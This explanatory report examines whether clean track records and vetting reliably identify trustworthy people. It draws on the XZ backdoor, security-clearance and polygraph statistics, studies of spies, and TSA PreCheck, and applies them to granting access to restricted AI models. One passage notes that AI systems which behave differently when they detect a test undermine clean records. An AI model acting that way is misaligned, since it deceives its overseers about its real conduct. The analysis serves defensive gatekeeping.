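Most accounts in the campaigns did almost nothing except give stars. They rarely reported problems, proposed changes or joined discussions, which take more effort to fake. A gatekeeper would therefore do better to look at such work than at a star count. That check would first exclude the impostors who make the least effort. About 15 per cent of the accounts already had more varied activity, however, and Jia Tan had years of it.

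Other records that people count can be abused in the same way. Paper mills inflate researchers' publication lists by selling them fabricated papers or a place among a paper's authors. Language models have made it easy to write vulnerability reports that look convincing, including reports of flaws that don't exist. Software maintainers then have to spend time disproving the false ones.

A credit in the CVE catalogue is harder to inflate than a star count because somebody normally has to accept that the flaw is real. But AI models now find many real flaws, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners showed. An applicant who runs a capable model over neglected code and reports the results may earn a legitimate credit without much skill. Anthropic could still learn something by asking the applicant to explain the flaw.

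### How much a clean record can rule out

A record of 1,000 requests to a restricted model without any known misuse doesn't show that the user's risk is close to zero, though people often conclude that it does. Surgeons used to make the same mistake about complications they hadn't yet seen, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple formula. If something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the upper 95 per cent limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

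The formula follows from asking how high the risk could be without making the clean record surprising. If each use has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of *n* clean uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table includes the exact numbers of clean trials that *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives for three common limits.

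| Clean uses | Highest incident rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4 |
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

After 1,000 clean uses, the gatekeeper can't rule out a rate of one incident in every 330 uses. That rate might be acceptable if an incident means a rude email. For a catastrophe, the gatekeeper might want the risk to be below one in a million per use, which would take about 3 million clean uses to show. At 100 uses a day, a user would need 82 years to build that record.

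A short, clean record can also do little to distinguish a dangerous user from a much safer one. A user with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on each use would get through 1,000 uses without one about 90 per cent of the time, and a user who was a hundred times safer would do so 99.9 per cent of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a related result for tests of AI models: below some rate of harm, no feasible number of clean trials is informative.

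The limit applies to each use, so the risk adds up with repeated use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which applies the formula to permissions for AI agents, considers a limit of 0.5 per cent per action. If the true failure rate were that high, 1,000 further actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one.

Missed incidents weaken the limit further. If the gatekeeper notices only one incident in ten, 1,000 apparently clean uses provide about as much evidence as 100 perfectly checked ones, and the limit rises from 0.3 per cent to 3 per cent. People with a reputation to protect may also hide their mistakes. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay buyer whose purchase went wrong by accident. The seller sent him a cheque for more than he had paid and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

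All these calculations assume that future uses resemble past ones, and the person being judged can deliberately break that assumption. The tester in the earlier example would never misuse the basic tier for $20,000 but would always misuse the advanced tier for $2 million. The tester chose when to behave, so the record isn't a random sample of their conduct. The gatekeeper could learn nothing about how the tester would use the advanced tier from even a million clean uses of the basic one.

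Supervision can have the same effect as low stakes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a clean record under review puts an upper bound on the failure rate under review, but an operator who wants to stop reviewing needs to know the rate without it. AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test create a similar problem.

### What a long record is still worth

Track records still have some use, because most people who might misuse access are less patient and less well funded than Jia Tan. In the signalling example, access was worth $30,000 to the opportunist and $5 million to the state-backed team. Suppose a month of convincing good work costs either of them $10,000, and that the opportunist is impatient, with a monthly δ of 0.9, while the team has a δ of 0.99.

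If the gatekeeper requires *k* months of good work before granting access, an impostor who pays *c* a month will go through with it only if:

δᵏ*B* > *c*(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ)

The opportunist would accept two months of probation but not three. The team would accept up to 178 months, or almost 15 years. A one-year probation would therefore keep out the opportunist without much burdening honest professionals. If 8 of the 10 dangerous applicants in a group of 1,000 were opportunists, the probation would leave only the two most capable and reduce the share of dangerous applicants from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

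A good record also gives its owner something to lose. Friedman and Resnick cite research on eBay showing that people made an effort to collect good comments and then to avoid bad ones. Negative comments lowered the prices some sellers could get. A gatekeeper can strengthen this effect by making continued access more valuable, which raises *v* in the formula, or by making a fresh start harder. Either change will matter to a business that hopes to keep its customers, but not to an impostor who plans to disappear after one betrayal.

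Even the XZ attacker gained very little from 28 months of preparation, because the account was worthless within five weeks of the backdoored release. The project kept most of the attacker's improvements and soon had more contributors than before. But this outcome depended on Freund noticing a half-second delay, and if he had missed it, the preparation might have looked well worth the effort.

Gatekeepers can also try to make waiting less profitable by increasing access gradually. Each month the team must decide whether to strike now or spend another $10,000 and wait. If it could gain $100,000 today, waiting a month is worthwhile only if the gain will have grown to more than about $111,000. If access always grows too slowly to make waiting worthwhile, the team does best to strike early, when it can do less damage. But at that pace, the possible gain would take about 14 years to rise from $100,000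 to $5 million, and honest users would have to wait just as long for the same access.

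## How well do security clearances pick out people who will betray trust?

The US government has judged people by their past conduct for much longer than AI companies have. It grants security clearances, which allow people to see classified information, based mainly on how they have behaved. Clearance failures are unusually well documented because the government prosecutes many of the spies it catches and researchers have studied their cases for decades.

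### From application to continuous vetting

An applicant starts with a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. For many years this was a form called the SF-86. In early 2026, agencies collected the first copies of its replacement, which should be easier to fill in, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council is the group of senior officials in charge of reforming the clearance system.

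Investigators then check the answers against criminal, credit and other records, and for a Top Secret clearance they also conduct interviews. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work and is responsible for 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). By the end of March 2026, its investigations were taking an average of 44 days for Secret clearances and 57 for Top Secret ones, excluding the slowest tenth.

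Next, an adjudicator compares the file with 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol, criminal conduct and past security violations. A problem under one guideline doesn't automatically disqualify the applicant. Adjudicators are supposed to judge the "whole person" by weighing favourable facts against unfavourable ones and asking how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and how likely it is to recur. Two careful adjudicators could reach different decisions about the same file. When a file contains little or nothing worrying, agencies can now let software decide by fixed rules, and 37 agencies do.

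The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders at set intervals, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten or fifteen for lower levels. It is replacing these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated checks repeatedly search holders' records for new entries, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt. Agencies requested 100 reinvestigations in the first quarter of 2026, down from 7,716 a year earlier.

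GAO (2025) reported that, according to the council, the government had enrolled everyone in national security positions. Enrolment is much lower in "public trust" jobs, which carry sensitive duties but don't involve classified information. The council had expected to enrol all of these workers by autumn 2025, but had enrolled only 35 per cent of them by March 2026. Across the whole vetted workforce, enrolment was 74 per cent. The council now aims to finish in September 2028, and it rates its own progress on managing risk as poor because agencies have adopted the changes too slowly.

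### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some agencies also use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. An examiner then judges from the recordings whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical agency that uses the polygraph to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies.

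The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if the agency tested one random spy and one random loyal employee, the spy would look more deceptive nine times out of ten. The National Research Council thinks the real polygraph is less accurate than that. The agency still has to decide how deceptive a result must look to count as a fail.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
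|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 0.5% (1 in 201) |
| Cautious | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 4.9% (about 1 in 20) |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which combines the accuracy of a test with the base rate:

P(spy | fail) = P(fail | spy) × P(spy) / [P(fail | spy) × P(spy) + P(fail | loyal) × P(loyal)]

At the sensitive setting, a spy has an 80 per cent chance of failing and a loyal employee has a 16 per cent chance, so the calculation is:

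0.8 × 0.001 / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

Someone who fails the test is about five times as likely to be a spy as the average employee. But loyal employees outnumber spies 999 to 1, so nearly everyone who fails is loyal. For spies to make up half of those who fail, the test would have to catch the same 8 spies with only 8 false alarms, which would require a false alarm rate 200 times lower.

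The cautious setting spares most loyal staff but misses 8 of the 10 spies. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

Doctors have the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and they usually solve it by giving everyone who tests positive a second, more accurate test. The National Research Council found no such test to follow the polygraph. If the polygraph's errors were independent, repeating it at the sensitive setting would narrow the suspects to about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees. But someone who fails the first time because tests make them anxious will probably be anxious the second time too. The agency would therefore have to investigate all 1,606 people who failed the first test. The National Research Council recommends that agencies use a failed test only as a reason to investigate, if they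 use the polygraph at all.

The real base rate is probably well below 1 in 1,000. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) counts about two Americans a year who began spying in the 1990s, when the Defense Department alone had over two million people with clearances. That is at most about one known spy per million cleared people per year, or 1 in 50,000 over a twenty-year career. If an agency tested a million such people at the sensitive setting, it would flag 16 spies and about 160,000 loyal employees. Even if nine spies escaped for every one discovered, the career rate would be 1 in 5,000.

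The evidence for the polygraph's accuracy also comes mostly from an easier task than security screening. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy asked about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. People know whether they took a particular file home yesterday, but asking whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may make them worry about a remark they made years ago. Spies can also train for the test. Cuban intelligence gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs before she became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017).

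The polygraph does sometimes help to catch a spy. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer who had been selling secrets to Russia since June 1994, didn't pass a routine test in October 1995. Investigators looked into his travel and finances and arrested him thirteen months after the test. The National Research Council thinks agencies should use a failed test this way, as a reason to investigate further, but one success doesn't show how many loyal officers also came under suspicion. The council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) describes how Congress had already told the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph programme and take the council's findings into account.

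### When spies decide to spy

Even a perfect lie detector test, given when people applied for clearance, would have missed most known spies, because they weren't yet planning to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff used public sources to study 150 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2001. They conclude that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to betray it. Most decide later, when they have the opportunity and their circumstances have changed.

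Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, had a clearance and worked on stealth technology. In 1984 his marriage failed and his debts mounted. His five-year reinvestigation was due, and he feared that investigators would find the debts and that he would lose his clearance and therefore his job. So he tried to sell classified documents to the Soviet Union. The FBI intercepted him, and he received two life sentences. His entry check could not have found the debts because he took them on later. The reinvestigation might have found them, but fear of it helped push him into the crime.

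Herbig and Wiskoff found that 27 per cent of the 150 had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death in the family, in the months before they tried to spy. The true share is probably higher, because newspapers rarely report the private lives of minor offenders. But many loyal people also have a crisis in any given year. In a later study of 209 people up to 2015, Herbig reported debt trouble in 68 cases and serious marital problems in 20.

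The most damaging spies tend to be people whom the government has trusted for years. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had also held the government's trust for years. Spies who succeeded in passing secrets were older, better educated and more often married than those whom the FBI caught at the first attempt. Herbig found that about half of those who began spying after 1989 were 40 or older. By that age, people may have a long clean record and access to much more valuable secrets. Herbig and Wiskoff criticised the government for spending most on new applicants when experienced staff posed the greater risk.

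Montes is an exception because she was already a Cuban agent when she began her career in intelligence. A fellow student, Marta Velazquez, recruited her in the mid-1980s. In March 1985 they flew to Madrid, where Cuban agents gave them false passports, and then travelled through Prague to Cuba for training. Montes then spied for about 17 years. An entry check could in principle have revealed her intention, but only by uncovering a trip that a professional intelligence service had arranged to hide. Her work as an analyst was real, and it earned her more access, much as Jia Tan's patches did at XZ Utils.

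In other cases, the person had committed a crime that the entry check could have found. John Walker had burglary convictions when he joined the US Navy, and he later sold its codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years. Roderick Ramsay robbed a bank the same year he enlisted in the Army, and he later helped sell NATO's plans for defending Europe.

### Common warning signs

Of the 150 spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied, 80 per cent showed at least one problem that the clearance guidelines cover. The study had no comparison group, so Herbig and Wiskoff couldn't say how many loyal clearance holders had the same problems. They accept that the problems can't predict espionage by themselves.

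Suppose that 40 per cent of loyal employees also have at least one of these problems at some point. In the National Research Council's group of 10,000, the guidelines would flag 8 spies and about 4,000 loyal employees. A flagged employee would have a 1 in 500 chance of being a spy, only twice the base rate. The 40 per cent is invented, but most of the flagged people would be spies only if the true share of loyal employees with such problems were far below 1 per cent.

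Each of these problems is also common in ordinary life. The table shows the share of the 150 spies for whom Herbig and Wiskoff found each problem in public sources. These shares are minimums, because the researchers had to count a problem as absent when nobody had reported it.

| Problem | Share of known spies |
|---|---|
| Relatives, friends or business abroad | 44% |
| Debts that made them willing to sell information | 39% |
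| Illegal drug use | 27% |
| Heavy drinking | 27% |
| Allegiance to another country or cause | 20% |
| Spending beyond their known income | 18% |
| Gambling | 9% |
| Crimes against people or property | 7% |

A guideline can still be worth having if it predicts something other than spying. An employee who drinks heavily may leave a secret document on a train without meaning to harm the country. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that the guidelines measure general judgement and reliability, so they are of some benefit to agencies even if they rarely identify a future spy.

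A clearance also controls only one route to secrets. Among people who began spying or committing related offences after 1989, Herbig found that 43 per cent held no clearance at the time. Across the whole study, 62 people had no clearance, and 21 of them worked with an accomplice who had access. Others relied on what they remembered from an old job or passed on unclassified information, which can also be a crime. A clearance also gives little protection if its holder lends it to someone else, as John Kurrle did.

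### What reinvestigations and colleagues missed

Herbig and Wiskoff identified at least six people who went through clearance checks while already spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviet and East German services. He lived lavishly and told conflicting stories about where the money came from, but he kept his Top Secret clearance and spied for seven years.

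The check worked better on David Boone, an Army codebreaker who volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1988. Investigators noticed his debts in 1990 and revoked his access, and he left the Army the next year. Nobody suspected him of spying until 1998. Removing a spy's access for an unrelated reason is usually the most that a background check can be expected to do. Identifying spies is the job of counterintelligence officers, who ask different questions.

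Continuous vetting should catch someone like Boone or Cavanagh sooner, since new debts appear in credit records. It may do less well with someone like Hall, because a successful spy can pay bills on time and credit files show little about cash. Some spies have no unusual income. Herbig found that 68 per cent of those who began after 1989 received no payment, often because the FBI stopped them first or because they acted out of loyalty to another country.

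Colleagues can notice things that aren't in any database. Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, copied too many documents, spent freely and boasted about knowing foreign agents. His co-workers reported him, and he went to prison. In 1983 Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin who was in serious distress, told his supervisors that they needed to take away his clearance. They sent him to counselling but let him keep his access because he would have been hard to replace. He then gave secrets to East Germany for six years. He later recalled that people had twice walked in while he was photographing documents, apologised for disturbing him and left.

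Carney's supervisors had the information and a reason not to use it, so better screening wouldn't have solved this problem. Co-workers have similar reasons not to report a colleague, since a friend may lose their job and most people with personal problems aren't spies. In a public poll that Herbig and Wiskoff cite, respondents split evenly between those who would report a colleague's security violation immediately and those who would speak to the colleague first.

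The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026) lists the number of alerts that DCSA reviews and the share about matters that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. That share is a useful measure of whether automated checks find anything new. A high share would show that the checks find problems people hide or overlook, but not how many of those problems would have led to a betrayal.

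Herbig reports that 37 per cent of the people who began spying before 1980 continued for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. Faster detection may explain some of the drop. But the study ends in 2015, so it can't include anyone from the later group who was still spying undetected, and someone who began in 2012 couldn't have reached five years by then. Both effects make recent spying careers look shorter than they are.

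### How a contractor met its targets

Agencies can judge an applicant only as well as the investigation allows, and the investigators have incentives of their own. From 1996 to 2014, a private company, US Investigations Services (USIS), did background checks for the federal Office of Personnel Management. Its contracts required it to review the quality of each investigation before submitting it to the office.

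The Justice Department alleged that USIS deliberately skipped many of these reviews between March 2008 and September 2012 to increase its revenue and profits. Staff called the practice "dumping" or "flushing". They released cases as complete, and the government paid for them, although some of their reports had not been reviewed as required. The department's 2014 lawsuit alleged at least 665,000 such cases, almost 40 per cent of the company's checks in that period, according to JURIST's *DOJ brings fraud charges on background check firm that cleared Snowden* (2014). Blake Percival, a former USIS executive, had filed the original whistleblower complaint.

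The allegation that the parties settled concerned missing reviews, which is narrower than JURIST's description of the checks as faked. An investigation without a review may still have been accurate. USIS and its parent company had filed for bankruptcy by the time of the settlement in 2015. They agreed to give up at least $30 million that they said the government owed them, or about $45 for each case. The settlement included no finding of liability.

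According to The Hill's *Background check company that screened Snowden to forfeit $30M*, USIS had also screened Edward Snowden, who leaked a large collection of intelligence documents in 2013. This doesn't show that a quality review would have stopped him, because a reviewer who notices that an investigator forgot to interview a former employer still can't tell whether the employee will later decide to leak documents.

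If the allegations are true, the case is still a clear example of Goodhart's law applying to the gatekeeper. The government wanted reliable information about people but paid for completed files, and USIS could complete more files by checking less. An adjudicator would have had trouble recognizing a file that hadn't been fully checked, because the skipped step was the one meant to catch mistakes.

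Contracting out didn't create the problem. In 1999 GAO examined 530 Defense Department investigations and found that the vast majority didn't meet federal standards, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2014). Half of the cases took at least 204 days, and 600,000 people were waiting for a reinvestigation. Managers with a backlog that large have a strong reason to count finished cases and less reason to check their quality.

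The same temptation exists today. "Get People to Work Faster" is the first of the council's four goals, and its main indicators for managing risk are enrolment rates and the adoption of new products. These are worth tracking, but an agency could improve all of them without making better decisions. The standard measure of speed, which Congress set in 2004, counts only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. An agency can therefore meet its target however long the remaining cases take, and those may include many of the applicants with complicated histories. The council has decided to start counting every case, even though this will make its reported times longer.

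### The people a clearance keeps out

Defenders of clearances can fairly object that a list of spies shows only the failures. Some people who would have spied never apply because they expect an investigator to find out about their past, and others are refused. These people don't appear in a study of espionage cases unless they find another way to spy.

The invented figures below show how much this can matter.

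| | If vetting works well | If vetting does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People who would spy if they got access | 100 | 20 |
| Put off from applying | 50 | 0 |
| Apply and get refused | 30 | 0 |
| Get a clearance and spy | 20 | 20 |

In the first case vetting prevents 80 per cent of the spying, and in the second it prevents none. In both cases the court records would show 20 spies who had all passed their checks. The government knows how many applicants it refuses, but it can't tell which of them would have spied.

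The same selection may make the guidelines look weaker than they are. If adjudicators refuse the applicants with the most alarming debts, the cleared workforce is mostly people whose debts are mild or recent. A researcher who compares spies with loyal staff in that workforce may find that debt hardly matters, partly because of this screening.

A direct test would be to clear a random sample of refused applicants and track how many betrayed trust, but no government is likely to do this with Top Secret files. A researcher could instead compare borderline applicants who happened to get a lenient adjudicator with similar applicants who got a strict one. But at one known spy per million cleared people per year, even 10,000 borderline applicants, once cleared, would produce an average of only 0.1 known spies in a decade. The researcher would have to count something more common, such as careless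 handling of documents, which may not predict spying.

Deterrence is just as hard to measure. The National Research Council thinks polygraph tests probably deter some violations, discourage some people who are poor security risks from applying, and lead some people to confess. It bases this on field reports and indirect research. The benefit depends on what people believe about the test, so a polygraph could deter spies even if it were no more accurate than chance. Belief in the test can also do harm, because managers who trust it too much may relax other precautions.

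Vetting probably deters applicants who have something in their past to hide and could easily take another job, but it probably has little effect on an agent like Montes, whose foreign employer trained her to pass. It also puts off honest people. The Performance Accountability Council says that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work because the process was so slow and burdensome.

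The government can also reduce the risk by giving fewer people access, which doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour. After the spy cases of the 1980s, the Defense Department cut the number of its clearance holders from 4.3 million in 1985 to 2.1 million in 2000. The number of Americans known to be spying also fell over those years, from a peak of 35 in 1985. But the Soviet Union, their main customer, collapsed in the same period, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the fall came from reducing access.

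## What have trusted-traveller programmes shown about lighter checks for approved people?

An airport checkpoint lets nearly everyone through, so the main decision is how closely to search each person. Trusted-traveller programmes give a lighter search to people who pass a background check in advance, and officers use the time saved to screen everyone else.

The largest US test of lighter checks for approved people is PreCheck, which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs at airport checkpoints. PreCheck passed one million members in March 2015, HSToday reported. At the time, members kept their shoes and belts on and left electronics and toiletries in their bags, according to Government Executive's *TSA Gave Expedited Screening to Former Domestic Terror Group Member* (2015).

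The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015) describes how TSA vets applicants. The agency compares their personal details and fingerprints with intelligence, police and immigration databases. It refuses anyone who matches an intelligence record, has a conviction for any of 28 listed offences, or is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. These checks cover identity and past conduct but not intentions.

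### The Carnival Booth argument

Before PreCheck, US airports tried the opposite approach of picking out the riskiest passengers. From 1999 a system called CAPS used a secret profile to score each passenger and flag those with the highest scores for extra checks. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at MIT, argued that a terrorist group could beat the system without ever seeing the profile:

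1. The group sends a member on an ordinary flight, carrying nothing illegal.
2. If officers single that member out, the group tries another.
3. The group repeats these trips until it finds someone whom the system consistently leaves alone.
4. It uses that person for the attack.

The test trips carry little risk, because officers who search an unarmed passenger find nothing. The trips are useless under random selection, because whether a passenger is searched on one trip doesn't affect the chance of a search on the next.

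Suppose an airport can search 8 per cent of passengers closely. It can choose all of them at random, or choose 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a close search finds a weapon 75 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 25 per cent. If *c* is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, the chances of catching the attacker are:

Random: 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%

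Profile: 0.75 × (0.02 + *c*) + 0.25 × (0.98 − *c*) = 26% + 0.5*c*

A group that has thoroughly tested which of its members the profile flags can choose an attacker who has almost no chance of being flagged. The chance of an arrest is then three percentage points lower than under random selection. The profile does better than random selection whenever the attacker's chance of being flagged is above 6 per cent. If the attacker hasn't tested the profile and has a 30 per cent chance of being flagged, the chance of an arrest rises to 41 per cent.

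Chakrabarti and Strauss overstate their case when they conclude that any such profile is bound to be less secure than random searches. By their own formula, the profile does slightly worse than random searches against groups that test it, but could do much better against everyone else. In their simulations, the profile became worse than random searches after a group member had made about four trips without being flagged. They had to guess how the secret scores were distributed, but the result changed little when they varied the guess.

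The argument also assumes that the group has patience, money and members who differ enough for at least one to get a low score. Members must be able to tell whether the system has flagged them, and their scores must stay roughly the same between trips. A lone attacker with a high score has nobody to send instead. But some groups can meet these conditions. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite a *Newsweek* report that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed on the same flights they later attacked.

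PreCheck gives clearer feedback than CAPS did, because applicants learn whether TSA has accepted them and the boarding pass carries a PreCheck mark. If a background check independently rejected each terrorist 90 per cent of the time, a group of ten applicants would still have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one member approved. But applying is riskier than taking a test flight, because each applicant gives the government a name and fingerprints.

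Testing the lane further normally costs a member at least a plane ticket. Schlappig (2026), in *Cool*, reported that in September 2026 TSA was letting PreCheck members at 13 airports go through security without a flight. That would have removed the cost. The next month TSA scaled back its new programme for non-travellers without giving a reason, according to Scripps News' *TSA scales back program that lets non-travelers access airport gates* (2026).

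### Searching by the square root of risk

An agency with accurate risk estimates still has to decide how much more often to search riskier people. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, the computer scientist William Press (2009) showed that searching in proportion to risk, so that someone with 16 times the risk is searched 16 times as often, is in some circumstances no better than ignoring the estimates.

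Press imagines one terrorist among *N* people who keep passing through checkpoints, where officers don't remember whom they have already searched. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that person *i* is the terrorist, and *qᵢ* the share of searches that fall on that person. If person *i* is the terrorist, officers need 1/*qᵢ* searches on average to find them. The overall average is therefore:

μ = Σ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*

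When *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*, every term is 1 and the total is *N*. Searching everyone equally, with *qᵢ* = 1/*N*, also gives *N*. The total is lowest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) gives a short proof. Under this rule, someone with 16 times the risk should be searched only four times as often. Searching in proportion to risk wastes effort because officers keep returning to the same innocent people.

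The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that this is the wrong goal for an airport. A terrorist with a bomb needs to get through only once, so officers should minimise the chance of missing the terrorist that day. If the risk estimates are right, they do this best by searching the riskiest people first. In Meng's example, the terrorist escapes 75 per cent of the time when everyone is equally likely to be searched, about 34 per cent under the square-root rule and 15 per cent when officers start with the highest risks.

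The ranking of the rules changes again if a terrorist group can choose whom to send. Suppose 100 of 1,000 travellers are each 16 times as likely to be the terrorist as each of the other 900, so there is a 64 per cent chance that the terrorist is among the 100. Officers can search 100 people a day, and a search always finds the weapon.

| Who gets searched | Share of searches on the riskier 100 | Average searches to find the terrorist over time | Chance of escape on one day | Chance of escape if a group sends a lower-risk member |
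|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| In proportion to risk | 64% | 1,000 | 58% | 96% |
| By square root of risk | 31% | 676 | 78% | 92% |
| Only the riskier 100 | 100% | No limit | 36% | 100% |

Searching only the riskier 100 people is the best rule for stopping an attack on a single day, but the worst against a group that has learned who is in the other 900. Giving everyone the same chance of being searched works best against such a group and worst on a single day. Press's rule is best for a long search and works tolerably well against a group that tests the system, but on a single day it misses far more than searching only the riskier 100 does. Meng accepts that terrorists may exploit any uneven rule. To choose the best rule, an agency would therefore need to know how its opponents behave as well as how risky each person is.

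Hoogstrate and Klaassen add that people who pass through often should have a lower chance of being searched on each visit, because every visit gives officers another chance to pick them. This makes sense when officers are looking for a fugitive, but less sense when a traveller could attack on any visit.

### When terrorists join the programme

Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examine whether the bargain survives if terrorists apply too. In their model, the total screening effort stays fixed, and any effort saved on members goes to everyone else. The chance of finding a weapon depends on the effort *r* spent on each traveller:

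P(detection) = 1 − e^(−*r*)

Each extra unit of effort therefore helps less than the one before. Suppose screening catches 60 per cent of terrorists, half of all travellers become members, and the agency shifts half the effort it spends on members to everyone else. Detection falls to about 37 per cent in the members' line and rises to about 75 per cent in the other. If terrorists split evenly between the lines, the average would be about 56 per cent, below the original 60. The programme improves security only if the background check, or terrorists' reluctance to apply, keeps enough of them out of the members' line.

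The next table assumes better initial screening, which catches 80 of every 100 terrorists and lets 20 through. It shows how many still get through when the agency makes the best possible cut in members' screening. The weaker background check rejects 70 per cent of terrorists and 20 per cent of innocent applicants, and the stronger one rejects 90 per cent and 10 per cent.

| Background check | Share of public who apply | No terrorists apply | A quarter apply | Half apply | All apply |
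|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Weaker | 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Stronger | 10% | 17.7 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| Stronger | 50% | 7.5 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

Public participation matters a great deal because each innocent member lets screeners spend more effort on the regular line. If half the public applies, the programme can reduce the number of terrorists who get through, even if some of them become members. If only a tenth applies, screeners have little effort to shift, and a few terrorists in the members' line can cancel the benefit.

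No figure in the table is above 20 because the agency can always screen everyone equally. A real agency could do worse by cutting approved travellers' screening too much. With the weaker check, if half the public and every terrorist apply, the best cut is about 16 per cent. A cut of 75 per cent would let about 26 terrorists through, six more than with no programme.

Security can also fall if the agency cuts screening for approved travellers without moving the saved effort to the other line. When half the public and a quarter of the terrorists apply under the weaker check, a 75 per cent cut lets 23.5 terrorists through, compared with 13.3 if officers move the saved effort.

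In their analysis, Jackson and colleagues capped the agency's cuts to members' screening at 75 per cent. Terrorists might trick or force an honest member into carrying a weapon, which a background check on that member wouldn't prevent. The remaining screening also offers some protection against members who become terrorists after joining. Similarly, most known American spies decided to spy only after getting their clearances.

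The model's estimate of the possible gains is probably too high, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, because terrorists who expect tighter screening may choose another target. A risk analysis of PreCheck itself, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016), found much smaller effects. It estimated that the programme probably improves risk reduction by up to 1 per cent under realistic assumptions and lowers it by about 0.1 per cent under the worst ones. The analysis also counted shorter queues as a substantial benefit. On these estimates, the strongest argument for PreCheck is that it saves time without making flying noticeably less safe.

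### The felon who never applied

Trusted-traveller programmes work better when more people take part, so agencies have a reason to fill the faster lanes. TSA filled its PreCheck lanes partly with people it hadn't fully vetted. In October 2013 it began using risk rules in Secure Flight, its system for checking passengers' details against watchlists, to give PreCheck screening to more passengers. It also let people without a PreCheck mark use the lanes at busy times, a practice called managed inclusion.

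On 29 June 2014 a former member of a domestic terrorist group arrived at a checkpoint with a PreCheck mark on the boarding pass. The traveller had been convicted of murder and explosives offences and had served years in prison. An officer recognised the traveller from media coverage, checked the identity documents and told a supervisor, who ordered the officer to take no further action.

The inspector general found that the traveller had never applied to PreCheck and would have failed its background check. The traveller's PreCheck mark came from the Secure Flight rules. Investigators couldn't see the vetting result for that flight, because TSA deletes such records within seven days of travel.

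The inspector general recommended limiting PreCheck to people TSA knew to be members of trusted groups. TSA refused, arguing that intelligence or police agencies would have put any traveller they considered a high risk to aviation on a watchlist. The inspector general replied that not everyone missing from a watchlist is low-risk, and that PreCheck would not need its list of disqualifying crimes if they were. The inspector general's argument seems better, since watchlists cover only people already under suspicion.

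TSA agreed to clarify when officers could send someone with a PreCheck mark to the standard lane. It said it had issued guidance in November 2014 and would review its written procedures. This dealt with the officer's hesitation but did not change the rules for assigning the mark.

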